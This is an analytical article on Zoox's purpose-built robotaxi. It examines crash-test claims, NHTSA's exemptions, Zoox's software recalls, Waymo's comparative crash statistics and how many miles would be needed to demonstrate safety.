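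The "equivalent" rating is Zoox's own assessment, based on the performance measures NHTSA uses to award stars. NHTSA awards stars after crash-testing a selection of new models each year. Neither NHTSA nor the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded group that runs its own crash tests, appears to have published a rating for the Zoox.

Levinson's colleagues described the five stars as a goal. In the 2021 safety report, Rosekind wrote that Zoox "intends" to provide that level of protection. He told Siemens the same year that the company had set the standard for itself because no regulation specified how well a vehicle with this seating should protect its riders. But GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, later repeated the claim as fact in a profile of the company.

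Zoox's engineers tested components on sleds and simulated thousands of impacts before building the first prototypes in 2018. They finished a first round of physical crash tests in 2019 and used the results to improve the design, according to Electrek's *Watch Zoox's driverless robotaxi endure crash tests, thanks to unique safety designs*. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox (2022) said it had completed physical testing for all applicable federal safety standards in the 18 months after unveiling the robotaxi, using many of the same laboratories that NHTSA uses.

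*Amazon-backed Zoox discusses self-driving crash tests* (2023), an unsigned trade report from Creative Collaboration, reports at least six crash tests. They included head-on, offset and angled crashes, a moving barrier driven into the side, and a fast impact from behind. The test dummies represented an average man and a small woman, so the tests don't show how well the fixed head restraints would protect somebody as tall as Rosekind.

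Zoox's general counsel said the vehicle met or exceeded the applicable requirements. The company released video of the crashes, but the published accounts contain no dummy readings, such as head acceleration or chest compression. NHTSA's public copy of the 2022 letter also omits Zoox's detailed technical answers. Without the dummy readings, outsiders can't work out the star rating any of the four seats would earn.

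Passing the federal tests doesn't establish the claim either. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve them. Zoox certified that its vehicle met Standard 208, which covers occupant crash protection, but NHTSA (2026) later exempted it from parts of that standard.

Amanda Prescott, Zoox's director of certification, told Grant that the federal crash standards assess only the front row and that Zoox set its own targets for the rear row. With carriage seating, the front row faces backward. If Zoox applied the rule literally, the required measurements in a head-on test came from dummies that pressed into their seat backs. The forward-facing dummies, which depended on the new frontal airbags, fell under Zoox's voluntary targets. Their readings would be the best evidence of how well the horseshoe works.

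The tests also predate the 2026 production version. Its extra cushioning may make little difference in a crash, but softer seats can change how a belt holds a rider, so Zoox would need to check.

### How well researchers understand backward-facing riders

Basic physics explains the advantages of a strong seat back, but researchers know much less about how adults get injured when they face backward. Grant described the injury mechanisms for reclined and backward-facing passengers as "largely unknown" and reported that NHTSA was taking part in research meant to identify them and to determine how realistically crash dummies and computer models of the body behave in these positions.

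Engineers are still adapting their crash dummies. Initial studies suggested modifying the Thor-50M, an advanced dummy that represents an average man, partly to protect its wiring from damage. Dummies for frontal crashes typically measure how far the breastbone moves toward the spine. This is a less useful indicator of injury when the force enters through the back, so a good score for a backward-facing dummy is weaker evidence of safety than the same score for a forward-facing one.

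TÜV Süd, a German testing company, has been using simulations and physical tests to study how occupants hit one another in different seating arrangements. Its chief test engineer, Filip Novotný, told Grant that new seating positions were pushing the limits of current seat belts and crash-test dummies.

Converted cars avoid most of these uncertainties because everybody faces forward. Their back seats may still protect people less well than a Zoox's forward-facing bench, which has frontal airbags and belts that tighten early. But a carmaker could install both in a conventional back seat without making half of the riders face backward.

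## What regulators, recalls and road mileage show

### From self-certification to exemption

The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards set minimum requirements for new vehicles. Several of them assume a human driver, including the rules on brake pedals and mirrors. In July 2022 Zoox announced that its robotaxi met every applicable standard, although the vehicle has neither pedals nor mirrors. Zoox didn't need NHTSA's approval to make this claim. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary of the investigation that followed, describes the company as "an outlier in the industry" for not applying for an exemption.

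NHTSA demanded the technical basis for the certification in September 2022, opened a formal investigation in March 2023 and inspected two of the vehicles. In December 2024 it sent Zoox a report describing multiple apparent violations. NHTSA's summary doesn't list them, but Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) describes the disagreement. NHTSA thought that even a vehicle without a driver needed certain hand and foot controls, as well as aids to human vision such as wipers and mirrors. Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith "under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. By this account, the dispute was more about missing equipment than about how well the vehicle stopped or protected its riders.

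On August 4, 2025, NHTSA exempted the robotaxis for a demonstration program and closed the investigation. It ordered Zoox to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with all applicable standards. Under the exemption letter (NHTSA, 2025), Zoox also couldn't keep fares. It had to keep the vehicles at or below 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph around Las Vegas, and could not operate them in heavy rain, snow or smoke. It had to report crashes within one business day and list hard braking, system failures and lost connections every month.

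NHTSA also required a way to move a stranded vehicle. Field staff had to be able to take control of it, and Zoox could drive it remotely for short recoveries. This partly makes up for the lack of pedals, provided the motors and steering still work.

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption later that month, and NHTSA granted it in July 2026. The exemption lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, until July 31, 2028. It covers parts of eight standards on windshield defrosting, windshield wiping, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, window glass and occupant crash protection.

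The last of these exemptions may cover only minor parts, although it sounds alarming. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* described the agency's planned changes to the interior-impact and crash-protection standards as updates for "sun visors and warning labels". A vehicle without a driver's sun visor has no place for the usual airbag warning.

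Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. It was still offering free rides in San Francisco in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

### What NHTSA decided

Zoox applied under a provision for vehicles that can't meet the standards but are at least as safe overall as vehicles that do. NHTSA agreed that the robotaxi qualified. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the systems on the Zoox "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle" (Claims Journal, *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, 2026).

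This finding covers the vehicle, for example whether it stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. NHTSA did not find that the automated driving system drives safely. In the grant notice, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, the agency wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver. It added that it had no authority to require a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. NHTSA is now funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance requirements for these systems.

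The decision supports Levinson against the view that a vehicle without pedals or mirrors must be less safe. It does little to support his argument against converting existing cars, because a converted car that keeps its controls can meet the ordinary standards, and "at least equal" safety does not have to mean greater safety.

NHTSA can use "Operational Authorizations" to change the limits on Zoox's operations as the technology develops. These let a company start under initial limits and ask for wider ones later, as Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* explains. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep all its remote operators in the United States. It can't sell the vehicles to the public.

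### The objections

The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to reject the application. Its best argument, in *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026), was that NHTSA would be setting policy for a whole industry through exemptions. It also cited the agency's guidance that an exemption shouldn't excuse a manufacturer just because a standard conflicts with its preferred design. Zoox did choose its design, but the law also allows an exemption when a vehicle is equally safe overall. NHTSA is also revising many of the same standards for all manufacturers, and expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes.

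The unions also complained that Zoox hadn't clearly defined the conditions in which its vehicle could operate safely, and they wanted NHTSA to approve any changes in advance. The Operational Authorizations largely meet that demand. A third concern, that the lack of driver's controls could trap riders in an emergency, is weaker because riders don't need a steering wheel to open the doors, although somebody could use one to drive away from a fire.

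Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios of autonomous vehicles in general that "there's no evidence yet that they're safe". Morrison responds to such concerns by saying that NHTSA will monitor the vehicles and can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. That is a reasonable way to limit the damage, but it means some of the safety evidence will come from rides with paying customers.

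### Testing without a safety driver

Because its robotaxi has no safety driver, Zoox relies on less direct kinds of evidence. It described them in August 2026 in a document that CleanTechnica reprinted as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*.

1. **Simulation.** Zoox searches through invented traffic scenarios for the conditions most likely to cause a collision. It also replays recordings of real drives through the latest software. It then weights the results of the invented scenarios by how often its fleet encounters such situations.
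2. **Closed courses.** Engineers stage scenes that are rare on the road and hard to simulate accurately. They also introduce faults into the robotaxi's hardware and software to see whether its backups work.
3. **Converted test cars.** Before Zoox clears new software for driverless use, it runs that software on public roads in its retrofitted cars, with human drivers monitoring it.
4. **A summed risk estimate.** Zoox's combined risk total also counts mistakes by remote staff. The company expresses it as miles per collision, injury and fatality, and each figure has to meet a target before a release.

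The total death rate from all causes matters most for vehicle design. Suppose driving mistakes caused 6 deaths per billion miles, vehicle faults 1 and operations 1, for a total of 8, or one death per 125 million miles. Halving the deaths from vehicle faults would improve that to one per 133 million miles, while halving those from driving mistakes would improve it to one per 200 million. With different rates, the vehicle could matter much more.

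Outsiders can't do this calculation with Zoox's real numbers. Zoox says its target is "significantly safer" than a human driver, but The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) pointed out that the company publishes neither the numerical target nor the figure its fleet has reached. The framework therefore shows that Zoox counts vehicle faults, but not how much its design has reduced them.

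### Recalls and crashes

Zoox filed five recalls between March 2025 and July 2026. All of them concerned software, and Zoox fixed the problems with updates.

| Recall | What happened | Vehicle in the incident | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Motorcycles hit two cars from behind in April 2024 | Converted, with safety drivers | Braked unnecessarily hard |
| May 1, 2025 | Collision with a car in Las Vegas | Purpose-built | Wrongly predicted that the car would pull out |
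| May 22, 2025 | An e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco | Purpose-built | Could lose track of a person lying beside the vehicle |
| December 2025 | 62 unnecessary lane crossings near intersections | Purpose-built in the first case described | Several routing and recognition errors |
| July 2026 | A robotaxi drove into a smoky fire scene | Purpose-built | Might not detect heavy smoke |

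In the March 2025 recall, Zoox told NHTSA that the braking problems had never occurred in its driverless robotaxis. That could reflect a real difference between the vehicles, or the robotaxis may have driven too little to encounter the same situations. Zoox updated the robotaxis' software anyway.

The first of the two May recalls followed a crash on April 8 in which nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the software could predict with too much confidence that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane. It then planned a path around a movement that never happened, and above 40 mph it might not have time to correct the mistake.

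The scooter crash a month later is more relevant to Levinson's claims about sensors. The rider fell right next to the stopped robotaxi, which then started to move but didn't touch them. Their minor injuries came from the initial collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the problem to software that could stop detecting a person lying close to the vehicle at speeds below 0.5 meters a second, about 1 mph. Corner sensors should cover this area especially well, but that coverage doesn't help if the software loses track of the person.

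Each of the two May recalls covered 270 vehicles, and the December one covered 332. All three included robotaxis and converted test cars because both ran the affected software. The December problem occurred more often than the May ones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox said its vehicles sometimes crossed a lane line and stopped in front of oncoming traffic, though none of these incidents caused a collision.

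The July 2026 recall covered only Zoox's 105 robotaxis. On June 20, an empty one drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene that emergency crews hadn't yet marked off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then backed up with guidance from a remote worker, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The demonstration exemption barred the vehicles from operating in heavy smoke unless they encountered it unexpectedly. Zoox changed the software to recognize smoke better but added no sensors.

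Converted cars make similar mistakes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones.

The recalls give no sign that Zoox's backup systems are faulty, but they don't show that the backups have prevented any crashes either. If the steering failed once per million miles, the robotaxis would have had about three failures so far, and the backup could have handled each one without anyone outside Zoox noticing. The monthly reports of system failures that NHTSA required under the demonstration exemption would be better evidence than the recalls.

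NHTSA had recorded 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, according to The Next Web. It is hard to judge the robotaxi's safety from that total. Dividing it by the robotaxis' mileage would be misleading, because Zoox also reports crashes involving its converted test cars, which drive autonomously too. The total also doesn't show how severe the crashes were or who was at fault.

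### Waymo's record with converted cars

Waymo has much better evidence. By the end of June 2026 it had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, largely in converted cars. Waymo compared its crashes in five metropolitan areas with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance there. Counting crashes regardless of fault, it found 82% fewer that injured someone, a difference of 841. That works out to about 185 injury crashes, against about 1,026 expected from human drivers.

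For serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%. In an earlier version of the analysis, with data through March, Waymo reported a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer crashes, over about 221 million miles. Human drivers would therefore have had about 50 such crashes, while Waymo had about 3. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction is probably at least 80%, if the human benchmark is right.

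Waymo chose that benchmark itself, so an outside study is valuable. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published one covering 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024 in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin. Its researchers read Waymo's crash reports, judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared those with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving.

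IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 68% lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

The study is limited because its data end in 2024 and deciding which crashes people would report takes judgment. Only 64 of the police-reportable crashes happened in driverless operation, according to Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Austin was an exception to the overall result, but it accounts for only about 7% of Waymo's mileage through March 2026, so its result probably depends on very few crashes. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for Zoox because only Waymo's mileage was available.

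These results seriously weaken any strong version of Levinson's argument, because converted cars already appear to avoid about four-fifths of injury crashes. The remaining fifth includes some crashes that other drivers cause and no robotaxi could avoid. A purpose-built vehicle could still protect its riders better in those crashes.

### How many miles Zoox would need

Zoox has driven too few miles for its death count to show much about its safety. The US had about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, which is 0.036 deaths over the 3 million miles Zoox has driven. At that rate, an average human driver would have a 96% chance of covering the same distance without a death, and a driver three times as dangerous would still have a 90% chance.

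Zoox would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about 3 deaths would be expected over that distance. If deaths occur independently, the chance of human drivers causing none would be *e*⁻³, or about 5%. A single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles. Even if the robotaxi were half as deadly as human drivers, it would have a 78% chance of at least one death in the first 250 million miles.

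Even at Levinson's planned 100,000 miles per vehicle per year, Zoox's 105 robotaxis would need about 24 years to cover 250 million miles. Waymo has only recently passed that distance. A fleet of 2,500, the number NHTSA allows Zoox to add in one year, could cover it in a year. Zipper (2026) answered "We Don't Know" in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, and he was right at least about deaths.

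Injuries are common enough to be useful much sooner, and Zoox could publish a comparison with human drivers now. Waymo's figures imply a human benchmark of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or about 11 in Zoox's 3 million. Five or fewer would be good evidence that Zoox was safer than human drivers, assuming the benchmark is about right for Las Vegas.

Testing Levinson's argument requires a harder comparison, between Zoox and robotaxis converted from ordinary cars, such as Waymo's. At Waymo's rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, Zoox would have about two in 3 million miles. Even if it were no safer than Waymo, it would have a 13% chance of having none. If the purpose-built design halved Waymo's rate, Zoox would need to drive about 30 million miles, on roads similar to Waymo's, to have an 80% chance of showing it.
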